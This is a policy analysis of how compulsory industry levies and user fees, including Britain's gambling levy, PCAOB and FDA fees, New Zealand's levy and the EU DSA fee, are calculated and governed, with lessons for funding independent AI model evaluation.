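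Other interviewees had different experiences. One British academic with 13 years in research had met less interference from the gambling industry than from any other funder. Another had felt no pressure from the Trust. These accounts are compatible with the complaints, because a funder has little reason to interfere with a project whose question it likes. An Australian researcher argued that funders influence research less by meddling with results than by setting fairly banal questions.

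The interviews can show how influence happens but not how often. Cassidy and colleagues drew some names at random but found many participants through recommendations from earlier ones, which tends to bring in people who know and agree with each other. Of the 34 people who refused to take part, 21 came from the industry. Academics who lost grants may also blame bias when their proposals were simply weak.

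### Comparing studies by who paid

A more direct way to look for bias is to compare studies that the industry funded with studies that it did not. Ladouceur and colleagues (2019) examined 29 studies of measures meant to make gambling safer, such as pop-up warnings and schemes that let gamblers ban themselves. They found no statistically significant association between funding source and any of eight study characteristics, including whether a study had a control group and whether it measured people more than once.

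The test was too weak to rule out large differences between industry-funded and other studies. Because Ladouceur and colleagues made many comparisons, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, was below 0.0025. Suppose that eight out of ten industry-funded studies lacked a control group, compared with two out of ten others (invented figures). The p-value would be about 0.023, nine times the limit, so even this large difference would have counted as no difference. The researchers acknowledged that their small sample might have hidden real effects.

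The selection criteria made a difference even harder to find. A study qualified only if it took place in a real gambling setting and had at least one of three features: a comparison group, repeated measurements or a recognised measurement scale. The comparison then covered these same features, among others, so the screening had already removed the studies with the poorest designs.

A team with some of the same members followed up with a much larger sample of 720 studies published between 2008 and 2018. They found that industry-funded studies were no more likely than others to confirm their authors' hypotheses. The larger sample resolves the complaint about size, but a confirmed hypothesis can be good or bad for the industry. An operator would welcome confirmation that pop-up warnings work, but not that faster slot machines cause more harm. This measure could therefore show no funding effect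 even if a funder got the answer it wanted every time.

In *Systems of funding for gambling research* (2020), GREO, a Canadian organisation that promotes the use of gambling research, urged caution about both papers. It noted that they examined only certain kinds of methodological bias, and that the gambling industry had directly funded the larger one. The funders included several national lotteries and ClubsNSW, which represents clubs in the Australian state of New South Wales. Alex Blaszczynski, who worked on both papers, had earlier received $1.2 million from the state's clubs industry for research on problem gambling, according to the World Economic Forum (2014). He defended that arrangement by saying that researchers need data held by the industry.

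Because of this funding, the main quantitative evidence against funding bias comes from people with a stake in the answer. That doesn't make the papers wrong, and the larger team declared its funding. The weaknesses in the method would matter just as much if a public body had paid for the research.

Poor disclosure makes it difficult to compare gambling research under voluntary and compulsory funding. Of 78 articles reviewed in *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, 27 per cent had direct industry funding, but another 26 per cent gave too little information to tell. Nearly half had no statement about conflicts of interest. Public and industry money were also hard to separate, since a quarter of the government-funded articles received money from agencies that gambling revenue supports. Only two of the eight British treatment studies covered by the review *Treatment of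 harmful gambling* gave details of their funding.

A better test would compare the studies' conclusions about products and policies, as researchers have done for sponsored drug trials. Even that test would miss the studies nobody funded, and the interviews suggest that much of the influence is over which studies get funded. The quantitative evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes what Cassidy and colleagues' interviewees described.

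### What compulsion fixes

The levy largely ends free riding. Online operators and software companies now pay £7 on a yield of about £640, so a company with a sizeable business can no longer leave the bill to its largest competitors. The total has also more than doubled from the £49.5 million that GambleAware received in 2023/24, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because operators could also donate to other approved bodies.

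Under a compulsory levy, an individual operator can no longer pressure a board by threatening to withdraw its donation. Companies can still jointly lobby ministers for lower rates, but that is slower and more public than a quiet remark at a board meeting.

The third change is that operators no longer choose who gets the money. Compulsion alone did not bring this about, because the old system already obliged every operator to give something but let it choose the amount and the recipient. Fixed rates removed the choice of amount, and the appointment of public commissioners removed the choice of recipient. The promise by six AI companies to hire external auditors leaves both choices with the companies, as the old British system did with operators. An AI fund that relied on opt-in fees would let developers decide even whether to pay.

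Changing who distributes the money has also made it acceptable to more recipients. NHS England, which would not take gambling companies' money from GambleAware, now spends at least half of England's share of a fund that the same companies finance. For AI, this wider acceptance may be as valuable as the extra revenue, because the evaluators most concerned about their independence are the most likely to refuse money from a developer.

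### What the levy leaves open

Under a levy, somebody still has to decide which questions to study. The money is reserved for research, prevention and treatment of gambling-related harm, and some people in the industry expect this to favour the industry's critics. Dan Waugh, an analyst at the consultancy Regulus Partners, called the levy a "money tree" for people with a moral distaste for gambling, according to Vixio's *UK Gambling Act Review*. Delfabbro, King and Blaszczynski (2022) make a related argument about public funding in general. They think government funders have made gambling research more prone to bias by focusing on reducing harm and demanding studies with a visible effect on policy.

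A researcher who wants a grant from a harm-reduction programme has little reason to propose a study that might find the harm exaggerated. The danger is that a fund set up to study harm would reward alarming answers, though studying harm does not in itself make it biased. The same applies to an AI evaluation fund that tests whether models are dangerous. Judging proposals on their methods and paying for studies that try to reproduce earlier findings would reduce this danger.

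In August 2025 The BMJ's *Doomed to failure* warned that the industry's influence still threatened levy-funded research. Most of the researchers whom Cassidy and colleagues interviewed had taken industry money directly or indirectly, so a new funder looking for experienced applicants and reviewers will find that many have such ties. Operators can also still make voluntary donations, which do not reduce the levy they owe but can fund research sympathetic to the industry.

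Access to data is a harder problem, because companies can refuse to share their data however much funding researchers have. Gambling companies record every bet a customer makes online, while outside researchers often have to rely on surveys and laboratory experiments. Cassidy and colleagues found that operators ignored or refused most requests for access. One industry interviewee described the tactic of being friendly at conferences and then never replying to emails. Another advised researchers to offer the company some tangible benefit.

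Macau shows that a levy does not guarantee researchers access to casinos. Its casinos pay 1.6 per cent of gross revenue to a foundation that supports research and many other causes, and several local researchers found grants easy to get. But academics at public institutions had to go through a long approval procedure to enter a casino at any time other than Chinese New Year. One who wanted to survey gamblers had to do it in the street.

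Cassidy and colleagues recommended a compulsory levy run by research councils, and also wanted operators to have to give researchers access as a condition of their licences. Britain had tried this condition with casinos licensed under the Gambling Act 2005, and a policy maker told them that the legal requirement had given researchers "some teeth". Such a condition works only if the regulator knows what to ask for. In another case, operators refused to give a researcher data, and the data the regulator then obtained were too incomplete to be much use. An AI levy would need a similar condition requiring developers to give evaluators access to their models.

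Finally, the government that distributes the levy also profits from gambling. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July* that the government received £590 million in online gaming duty in July 2026, 108 per cent more than a year earlier, after the rate rose to 40 per cent. That month's receipts were almost five times what the levy raised in a year. Research that led to strict limits on online casino games could cost the Treasury far more than the whole research programme does, and the Treasury jointly approves levy spending. Ring-fencing stops the Treasury from diverting the levy to other purposes, but doesn't remove its financial interest in what the research finds. UKRI, which chooses most of the projects, is further from the tax revenue, but it also answers to a government department.

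## How a levy is calculated and collected

A levy can be set as a fixed rate or as a fixed total to be raised. Ministers set Britain's gambling levy as a percentage for each type of licence, so its income rises and falls with the industry's revenue. For New Zealand's gambling levy, two US fees and the European Union's charge on large online platforms, officials start with a total and divide it among the payers. If a company escapes a fixed-rate levy, the fund loses money, but under a fixed total the other payers cover its share, so they have a reason to watch each other.

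### Who is liable

A levy can charge companies other than those being overseen. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit US public companies, but most of its money comes from the companies whose accounts those firms check, so no audit firm can cut off its funding by withholding a fee. An AI levy could likewise charge businesses that use AI as well as the developers. Kalkar and colleagues want such businesses to contribute as the market for verification grows to include them.

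A list of payers can go out of date. *Tobacco User Fees*, published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says the agency funds its tobacco work from fees on cigarettes, cigars, snuff, chewing tobacco, pipe tobacco and roll-your-own tobacco. The list omits e-cigarettes, which the FDA also regulates. A bill that Senator Jeanne Shaheen introduced in the US Congress in March 2026 would charge the missing classes from fiscal year 2029. New Zealand's Gambling Commission (2022) wanted ministers to consider adding online gambling to the country's gambling levy because a growing number of people were seeking help for it. An AI levy that named today's products could similarly miss the next kind of system.

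Exemptions can also make a levy hard to calculate. After a court ruling on premium cigars, the FDA decided in 2026 not to charge fees on them. But it calculates each cigar company's share from excise taxes, and it could not recalculate what each company owed because it had no information on how much of the tax was for premium cigars. If an AI levy exempted models built for scientific research, developers would have to keep separate accounts for them from the start.

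### The base

A levy's base is the quantity used to work out each payer's share. The PCAOB uses market value. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it divides a company's average monthly market value over the previous calendar year by the sum for all paying companies. If a company is worth $50 billion and the total is $50 trillion, the company owes 0.1 per cent of the bill, or about $280,000 of the $280.3 million that public companies owed for 2026. The PCAOB counts investment funds at a tenth of their value.

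A company cannot easily manipulate its market value to reduce a small fee, and the PCAOB gets its figures from established data providers instead of asking the payers. But a developer whose shares do not trade has no market price, and a technology company's share price reflects all its other businesses as well as AI.

The FDA uses market share to allocate its tobacco user fees. It first divides the total, $712 million for fiscal year 2026, among six product classes according to estimated excise taxes. Cigarettes account for 83.9 per cent and cigars for 13.6 per cent, according to the FDA's *Tobacco User Fee Assessment Formulation by Product Class*. Each manufacturer or importer then pays in proportion to its share of its class. The tax authorities have already collected the data, so the FDA does not have to measure the market itself. No tax authority yet collects a tax on AI models that could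 serve the same purpose.

Regulators of online platforms calculate their fees on other bases. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom charges online services according to their worldwide revenue, above a threshold that ministers set. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on illegal content and other risks online, the European Commission estimates the cost of supervising the largest platforms and search engines in the following year, then divides it among them in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU.

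### New Zealand's formula

None of these bases measures harm. New Zealand's gambling levy tries to, by counting the people who seek help. The Gambling Commission there publishes the formula from the Gambling Act 2003, which produces a rate for each sector, such as casinos or lotteries:

levy rate = ({[(A × W1) + (B × W2)] × C} ± R) ÷ D

A is the sector's share of what players spend, and B is its share of the people who seek help from problem gambling services. W1 and W2 are weights that sum to 1. C is the cost the levy must recover, R corrects for any past overpayment or underpayment by the sector, and D is the sector's forecast player spending.

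Take a sector with 40 per cent of spending and 60 per cent of help-seekers, and weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Its share of the cost is

(0.4 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54

or 54 per cent. If the total cost is $20 million (an invented figure), the sector owes $10.8 million. Suppose it overpaid by $0.8 million last time, so that it now owes $10 million. If players are likely to spend $1 billion in the sector, the levy rate is 1 per cent.

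The weights of 0.3 and 0.7 come from the New Zealand Government's *Gambling (Problem Gambling Levy) Regulations 2019* (2019). The choice of weights has caused disputes, because a sector whose share of help-seekers is smaller than its share of spending pays less when help-seeking counts for more. A report by the Gambling Commission (2015) includes the argument that weights of 5:95 or 10:90 do not fit the public health approach that the Act requires, and that the burden should fall more evenly. In the example above, a weighting of 5:95 would raise the sector's share from 54 to 59 per cent.

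The New Zealand Government's *Stage 2 Cost Recovery Impact Statement* describes spending and help-seeking as stand-ins for harm, and the Act allows no other measures. Both are imperfect. Some people with gambling problems never seek help, and a sector could appear more harmful simply because its customers know where to find a counsellor.

An AI levy could be based on the number of safety incidents, much as a gambling levy can be based on the number of people who seek help. Developers whose systems caused more trouble would pay more, which would answer the objection that a levy on turnover does not reward caution. For gambling, the people who seek help are seen by counsellors rather than casinos. But if AI developers reported their own incidents, they would raise their own bills, so they would have a reason to investigate less or to classify serious failures as minor.

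### Thresholds

Billing a small payer costs nearly as much as billing a large one but brings in little money. In 2003 the largest 1,000 companies were due to pay about 87 per cent of the PCAOB's fees, while nearly 62 per cent of payers owed $1,000 or less, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Notifies Public Companies What Oversight Will Cost*. The PCAOB now charges companies only if their average market value is above $75 million, or $500 million for investment funds.

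The threshold can cause disputes. Under the DSA, a service comes under the Commission's direct supervision, and so owes the fee, once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, warns that smaller services may not know whether they have crossed the threshold, because there is no clear method for counting users. If crossing a threshold makes the whole base chargeable, a company just above it also has a strong reason to get back under it. Charging only the part above the threshold removes the sudden jump in the fee. Kalkar and colleagues favour a sliding scale for AI companies, with fees that also depend on how much work an evaluation requires.

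### The cap on the DSA fee

The DSA caps each provider's fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income, or profit, in the previous financial year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) treats profit as a measure of ability to pay. If a company belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the cap is based on the group's profit, since the company can draw on the group's money. The Commission reassigns any amount above a provider's cap to the providers still below theirs, and repeats this until it has assigned the full cost.

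Suppose three platforms with equal numbers of users must share a cost of €30 million. Each starts with a share of €10 million. The first has a profit of €100 billion, so its cap is €50 million. The second has a profit of €10 billion, so its cap is €5 million. The third made a loss, so its cap is zero. The second platform therefore pays €5 million, the third pays nothing, and the first pays the remaining €25 million, which is 83 per cent of the cost, although it has only a third of the users.

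In the fee's first year, the Commission needed €45.2 million, and preliminary calculations had Alphabet and Meta paying about €31 million of it, as Bloomberg News reported in *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023). X and Amazon were to pay nothing because they had made losses in 2022, even though Amazon's revenue that year was $514 billion. Snapchat's owner, Snap, confirmed that it would pay nothing either. Meta later complained that loss-making companies with vast numbers of users could avoid the fee, according to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025).

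A cap protects a struggling company from a bill it cannot afford, but profit is a poor guide to whether a company can pay. A company can make a loss because it is investing heavily, while still having plenty of cash. It may also need more supervision than a profitable rival. Britain's revenue-based fee avoids this weakness because a company with no profit can still have large revenue.

### The Meta and TikTok rulings

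Platforms had counted their users in different ways, and some treated their methods as confidential. For the 2023 fee, the Commission therefore used estimates from two outside data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached its method to each company's bill. Meta and TikTok sued, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the bills for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025).

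In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union faulted the Commission only for putting its method for counting users in the wrong document. User numbers were essential to the fee, so the DSA required the method to be set out in a delegated act. This is a type of regulation on which the Commission must consult national experts, and the European Parliament and member governments can object to it. The judges accepted that the Commission could apply one method to every platform and use outside data instead of the companies' own counts. They did not decide TikTok's complaints about the income cap.

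Neither company received an immediate refund. The General Court kept TikTok's bill in effect until the Commission corrected the fault, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, because refunds could have left the Commission without money to supervise the platforms. The Commission appealed against the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and the TikTok ruling was also under appeal by March 2026. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven continuing cases over three years of fees, involving Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat. Challenges were still pending in August 2026.

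Some of the newer cases contest the use of group-wide profit, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). A win on that point could do more lasting damage than the 2025 rulings. The Commission can respond to those rulings by moving its counting method into a delegated act, but if only the platform subsidiary's profit counted, a group could lower the cap on its fee by booking profits elsewhere. An AI levy would face the same risk, which legislators could reduce by defining both the payer and the method of measurement in the law itself.

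### Who approves the total

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, approves the PCAOB's budget and fee. The fee may not exceed the costs the PCAOB can lawfully recover. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the steps. In March 2025 the PCAOB set out its plans for 2026, and the SEC replied with guidance. SEC staff then examined a preliminary budget and held meetings about it. A lapse in government funding delayed the SEC's response until 26 November. The PCAOB adopted the budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January, three weeks into the year it covered.

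The PCAOB's approved budget for 2026 was $362.1 million, down 9.4 per cent, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The fee fell by 18.4 per cent to $306 million, of which brokers and dealers owed $25.7 million. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called oversight of the PCAOB "a crucial check" on its authority over audit firms and compared the fee to a tax, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The PCAOB has adopted a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, but the SEC must still approve it, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

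The cuts suggest that a compulsory fee does not guarantee a stable income when another body reviews the total every year. They are not evidence that payers influenced the SEC, and some of the spending may have been wasteful. General cuts to government spending can also apply to money raised from industry. The White House budget office decided that automatic federal cuts apply to the PCAOB, which must therefore hold back $20.6 million in 2026 but can use the $22.8 million it held back in 2025.

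The other systems leave the decision to different people:

- **FDA tobacco fees.** Congress writes the yearly total into law, which keeps it out of annual bargaining but lets inflation erode it. Shaheen's bill would raise the total and link it to consumer prices.
- **New Zealand's gambling levy.** The Ministry of Health estimates the cost of its strategy for three years and consults the gambling sectors and treatment providers. The Gambling Commission then makes recommendations to ministers.
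- **The DSA fee.** The Commission estimates its own costs, then reports what it spent to the European Parliament and member governments.

The Commission expected to spend €58.2 million on supervision in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. The surplus of €15.7 million will count towards its costs for 2027. An AI fund could easily underspend in its first years too, because the specialists it would need are scarce. If every surplus reduced later bills, payers would gain whenever the fund failed to hire. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require sufficient reserves and settle in advance what happens to unused money.

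### Collecting the money

The PCAOB's fee is due 30 days after the invoice, and late payers owe interest at 6 per cent a year. The stronger sanction is that a company's auditor may not sign an unqualified opinion (a clean report on the accounts) while the fee is overdue. A company that disputes its bill can petition for a correction within 60 days, and its auditor may sign while the petition is pending. A one-time exception is also available to a company that urgently needs the report for a filing.

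The Commission collects DSA fees in advance, so the fees it charged in 2025 pay for supervision in 2026. Late payers owe interest at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's refinancing rate. Every provider, including those that were suing, met the deadline for paying its share of the €54.8 million charged in 2025. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluation to be paid for in advance too, with legal powers to recover unpaid bills and a plan for payers that become insolvent.

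Applying the PCAOB's sanction for nonpayment unchanged to AI developers would be a mistake. If evaluators could not report on a developer with an overdue bill, a developer expecting bad results could delay the report by not paying. A better rule would let the evaluation continue and bar the developer from selling to government or releasing a new model until it had paid.

### Dividing $100 million among five AI developers

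Suppose an AI evaluation fund needs $100 million a year from five fictional developers. Alder is a large technology company with its own data centres. Birch and Cedar earn nearly all their money from AI, and Birch rents most of its computers. Dogwood is a social media company that builds data centres and gives its models away. Elm is a start-up. The fund could divide the bill by AI revenue, by capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) or by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train its models.

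| Developer | AI revenue | Bill | Capital spending | Bill | Training compute (10²⁶ operations) | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $30bn | $30m | $110bn | $55m | 50 | $25m |
| Birch | $40bn | $40m | $10bn | $5m | 60 | $30m |
| Cedar | $20bn | $20m | $20bn | $10m | 30 | $15m |
| Dogwood | $4bn | $4m | $58bn | $29m | 50 | $25m |
| Elm | $6bn | $6m | $2bn | $1m | 10 | $5m |
| Total | $100bn | $100m | $200bn | $100m | 200 | $100m |

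Birch pays the largest share of the levy if it is based on AI revenue (40 per cent) or training compute (30 per cent). If it is based on capital spending, Alder pays the most, at 55 per cent, and Birch's bill is $5 million, compared with $40 million under AI revenue. One proposal for AI would set a fixed charge of 0.05 per cent on capital spending, which would also raise $100 million from these five developers. Developers will probably argue about the base at least as hard as about the total.

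AI revenue is the easiest base to reduce through accounting. Alder could include its AI model in a subscription to office software and attribute most of the price to the software. If it reported $10 billion in AI revenue instead of $30 billion, its share of the levy would fall from 30 to 12.5 per cent. Because the levy's total is fixed, Birch's bill would rise from $40 million to $50 million, even though its own AI revenue had not changed. Counting each company's entire revenue would prevent this. But if Alder's total revenue were $400 billion and Dogwood's $200 billion, they would pay 90 per cent of the levy, mostly because of revenue from advertising and other businesses.

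Capital spending appears in company accounts, which makes it easier to check. A developer can avoid capital spending by renting, as Birch does, or by letting a separate company own the buildings. If Alder moved $50 billion of new data centres into a joint venture and leased them back, its share would fall from 55 to 40 per cent. The law could count leased capacity as if the developer owned it, but would then need a rule for data centres that serve many customers.

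Training compute is closer to what evaluators examine, because developers generally need a lot of it to build the most capable models. But outsiders cannot look it up as they can a share price, so Birch could report only its final training runs and leave out experiments and failed attempts. If the omitted work made up 25 of its 60 units, its share would fall from 30 to 20 per cent. A developer could also build on someone else's model, or improve its products by using more computing power when they answer questions, which a levy on training would not count.

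Adding the DSA's cap to the AI revenue base would leave the fund short. Suppose Alder makes a profit of $100 billion and Dogwood $60 billion, while Birch, Cedar and Elm make losses and so pay nothing. With the cap at 0.05 per cent of profit, Alder pays at most $50 million and Dogwood at most $30 million, so the fund can't collect the last $20 million of its $100 million from anyone. The EU's method of moving unpaid shares to other companies works only if enough of them are profitable.

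Combining two bases, as New Zealand does, would reduce the savings from each trick. If AI revenue and training compute each determined half the bill, Alder would save $8.75 million by under-reporting its AI revenue, half of what it would save if the levy were based on AI revenue alone. The fund would have to audit two figures for each developer, which is manageable with five payers.

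## Drug user fees and negotiated review targets

Drug companies also pay fees to the FDA, but unlike tobacco companies they negotiate with it over what it will do in return. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), their fees now pay for most of the agency's work reviewing new medicines, and the FDA commits to review deadlines. Reviews have become much faster since 1992. Researchers disagree about whether they have also become less careful and, if so, whether the fees are the cause.

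### The 1992 bargain

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has reviewed the evidence that it is safe and effective. In 1992 the average review took more than 29 months, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), and 70 per cent of new medicines won approval in another country first. The American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement* describes long backlogs and unpredictable waits. Patients went without treatments already sold abroad, and companies lost sales while their patents ran down. Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in exchange for the agency's commitment to faster reviews. Congress must renew the law every five years to keep it in force, and has done so six times.

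Companies pay two kinds of fee. In the financial year that began in October 2026, the fee for an application is $4,600,753 if it includes clinical data and half that if it doesn't, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product that does not qualify for an exemption.

The FDA aims to raise 80 per cent of its fee income from annual charges, which are steadier than application fees. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, application fees brought in 25 per cent less than expected in the 2024 financial year. Total fee income was only 0.1 per cent short, because the annual charges brought in more than expected. An AI fund that charged only per evaluation would lose income whenever developers released fewer models. An annual charge on every model in use would help keep evaluators employed between releases.

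In the 2025 financial year the FDA spent $1.76 billion on drug review, and fees covered 77 per cent of it, up from 74 per cent four years earlier. The FDA pools the fees, so a company does not directly pay the people who review its drug. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, suggests otherwise when it describes a reviewer paid through a particular applicant's fees. Its broader concern has more substance, because the FDA does have to account to the companies it reviews for how it spends their money and whether it meets its deadlines.

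### The floor on public funding

PDUFA sets conditions on collecting and spending user fees to guard against Congress cutting the FDA's public funding by the same amount. Congress must specify in each year's budget how much the FDA may collect. Public funding for the agency's salaries and expenses, excluding fees, may not fall below the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, with a similar adjustment.

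To work out the last of these, the FDA multiplies its 1997 spending by an adjustment factor, which was about 1.944 in 2025:

$147.96 million × 1.944 ≈ $287.6 million

It actually spent $399.0 million of public money, 39 per cent more than the minimum.

The floor sets a minimum amount of public spending rather than a minimum share of the budget. Because the cost of the drug review programme has grown much faster than inflation, the floor equalled only 16 per cent of that cost in 2025. If public spending had dropped to the floor and fees had made up the difference, the companies' share would have risen from 77 to 84 per cent without breaking the rule. An AI law could set the public contribution as a share of the fund instead, but legislators would then have to find more public money every time they raised the levy.

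Drug companies want to keep the floor on public funding. In November 2025, the FDA asked for more flexibility over the funding conditions because its budget was uncertain, according to its minutes (FDA, 2025). Minutes from the following month show that the industry refused to loosen the spending requirement, arguing that companies might end up paying an even greater share (FDA, 2025). On this point, the companies' interest coincides with the public's. But if public funding fell below the floor, the FDA would also lose its right to the fees, and with it most of the money for drug review.

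### The review deadlines

The FDA aims to decide 90 per cent of applications on time. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the deadline is ten months for a standard review and six months for a priority review, which the FDA gives to drugs that could significantly improve treatment. Both periods start after a 60-day period in which the agency checks that the application is complete, so a company waits about twelve months after applying, or eight for a priority review.

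The FDA usually meets its review goals. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, it met all ten for applications received in the 2024 financial year. By September 2025 it was meeting eight of the ten for the next year's applications, and each miss was due to a single late decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports median approval times of 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones, almost exactly the deadlines, so the FDA appears to use nearly all the time it has.

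A deadline requires the FDA to make a decision, but not to approve the drug. The agency can send the company a "complete response letter", which declines to approve the drug in its present form and lists the problems. Preliminary figures for applications filed in the 2024 financial year show that the FDA approved 76 per cent of priority applications and 68 per cent of standard ones in the first round. A reviewer who still has doubts near the deadline can recommend refusal or let the date pass. But a refusal must be defensible against the company's objections, and a missed deadline counts against the agency in its next report to Congress. A reviewer whose doubts are vague may therefore see approval as the easiest choice.

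### Who sits at the table

The deadlines appear in a "commitment letter" that the FDA negotiates with the industry before each renewal of the law. The industry's negotiators come from two trade associations, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), and their member companies, according to AgencyIQ's *Understanding the nuts and bolts of the reauthorization process for PDUFA VIII*. A steering committee leads the talks, and smaller groups work on subjects such as finance and manufacturing.

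The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 meetings with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026. By 9 January the FDA had held three meetings with patients' groups, consumer advocates and other outsiders. The industry meetings were divided among six groups, so the difference is somewhat smaller than it looks, but outsiders could not attend any of them. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer organisation, complained that industry negotiations controlled the process and wanted Congress to provide enough public money to bring the fees as close to zero as possible.

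The minutes of the first finance meeting show that companies wanted to limit new staff, cap the adjustment for inflation, and remove the adjustment that raises fees when the FDA's workload grows. Earlier in the meeting, the FDA had said that by many measures its workload had grown faster than its staff over the last three agreements. Companies have an ordinary interest in controlling their costs, but a payer that can hold down the number of reviewers can weaken the scrutiny of its products without interfering in any particular review.

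Companies sometimes made concessions. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and the FDA noticed that some companies won approval for a rare disease and later added a common disease to the approval without paying. It proposed charging the fee when they did so. According to minutes published by the FDA (2025), companies replied that the law's exemption was meant as an incentive and that a charge could discourage small firms from working on rare diseases. The FDA pointed out that some of these drugs had large sales and that other companies were paying higher fees to make up for the exemption. The two sides settled on half the fee.

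The companies that pay the fees also have a say in how the FDA looks for problems after a drug goes on sale. In January 2026 the FDA and the industry agreed in principle on resources for post-market safety work. The companies' interests differ more from the public's on safety monitoring than on review speed. A faster review gets a good drug to patients sooner and brings its maker more sales, but a company gains little from a search for faults in a drug that already sells well. For PDUFA's first ten years, the law barred the FDA from spending the fees on safety monitoring after approval. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and removed most of what remained in 2007. Ring-fencing can therefore weaken oversight if legislators define the permitted purpose too narrowly, as they would if they let an AI levy fund only testing before release.

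The negotiations can also reduce what the public sees. In another finance meeting, the FDA proposed dropping its commitment to hold a public meeting on the programme's finances, to make room for technical meetings that the industry requested. It agreed to publish minutes of the new meetings, however.

### The agreement for 2028 to 2032

The current law expires on 30 September 2027. On 20 April 2026, the FDA gave consumer groups an overview of the proposed replacement, and they raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026). In a half-hour meeting a month later, officials confirmed that negotiations with the industry had closed (FDA, 2026).

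The FDA published the proposed commitment letter on 14 August and took comments until 16 October. At a public meeting in September, trade association representatives presented the proposals alongside FDA officials, according to the agenda for the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026). The agreement must reach Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior FDA official expects November's congressional elections to make little difference.

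Congress can reject or rewrite the agreement, but it has little time to do so. If it misses the September deadline, the FDA loses its power to collect the fees that pay for three-quarters of drug review. The agency's reserves at the end of fiscal year 2025 would have lasted about eleven and a half weeks. A lapse would hurt the agency, the companies and patients waiting for new drugs, so members of Congress have a strong reason to accept whatever the negotiators have agreed.

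The agreement keeps the existing review timelines, according to BIO's *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026). Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes it as the first in thirty years to become shorter, cheaper and lighter on hiring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) sets out some of the changes:

- **A longer deadline in some cases.** If a factory inspection finds problems and the company meets the FDA to discuss them, the agency may extend the deadline once, by three months.
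- **An outside assessment of reviews.** A third party will look for ways to reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions.
- **Discounts for American research.** A company will pay half the application fee if its application includes data from an early trial in the United States that began after 1 October 2027. This change needs legislation.

The outside assessment will mainly cover problems that matter to applicants. The Chamber of Commerce had complained that the FDA refuses too many drugs that it later approves. An assessment of the opposite error would count the approved drugs that later proved unsafe and check whether reviewers had missed warning signs. An AI fund that set targets for its evaluators would need to measure both kinds of mistake, because developers will reliably complain about unnecessary delays but not about faults that evaluators miss.

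### Cuts at the FDA

The Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly 20 per cent of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). ITIF, a technology policy institute, warned of significant disruption to drug review and safety monitoring.

The effect of the staff cuts on drug review is hard to see in the figures for the 2025 financial year, which ended about six months after the main cuts. Staff time spent on drug review rose by 3 per cent, to the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees, although time from the office responsible for inspections fell by 18 per cent. Payroll spending from fees rose by 6 per cent. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that industry negotiators questioned this rise in a year of staff cuts. Part of the explanation may be that the FDA counts paid leave as time worked, so employees on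 leave before their dismissal could still appear in the total. The FDA confirmed that it could also use the fees to pay for former employees' benefits.

The deadline figures are no more conclusive. By September 2025 the FDA had decided only four of that year's 30 standard applications for new drugs. All four decisions were on time, but the difficult applications had not yet been decided.

The accounts show that unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million. Spending of fee income on operations, which excludes staff and rent, fell by a third in what the FDA called a one-time reduction. The FDA's centre for drug evaluation had filled only one of the four new reviewer positions that the workload adjustment was meant to fund. Fees could protect the FDA's budget, but they could not stop the government from cutting its staff. Evaluators at a government institute funded by an AI levy would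 be exposed to the same kind of cuts. A fund that paid outside organisations would be safer, provided ministers could not block its grants.

### Why reviews became faster

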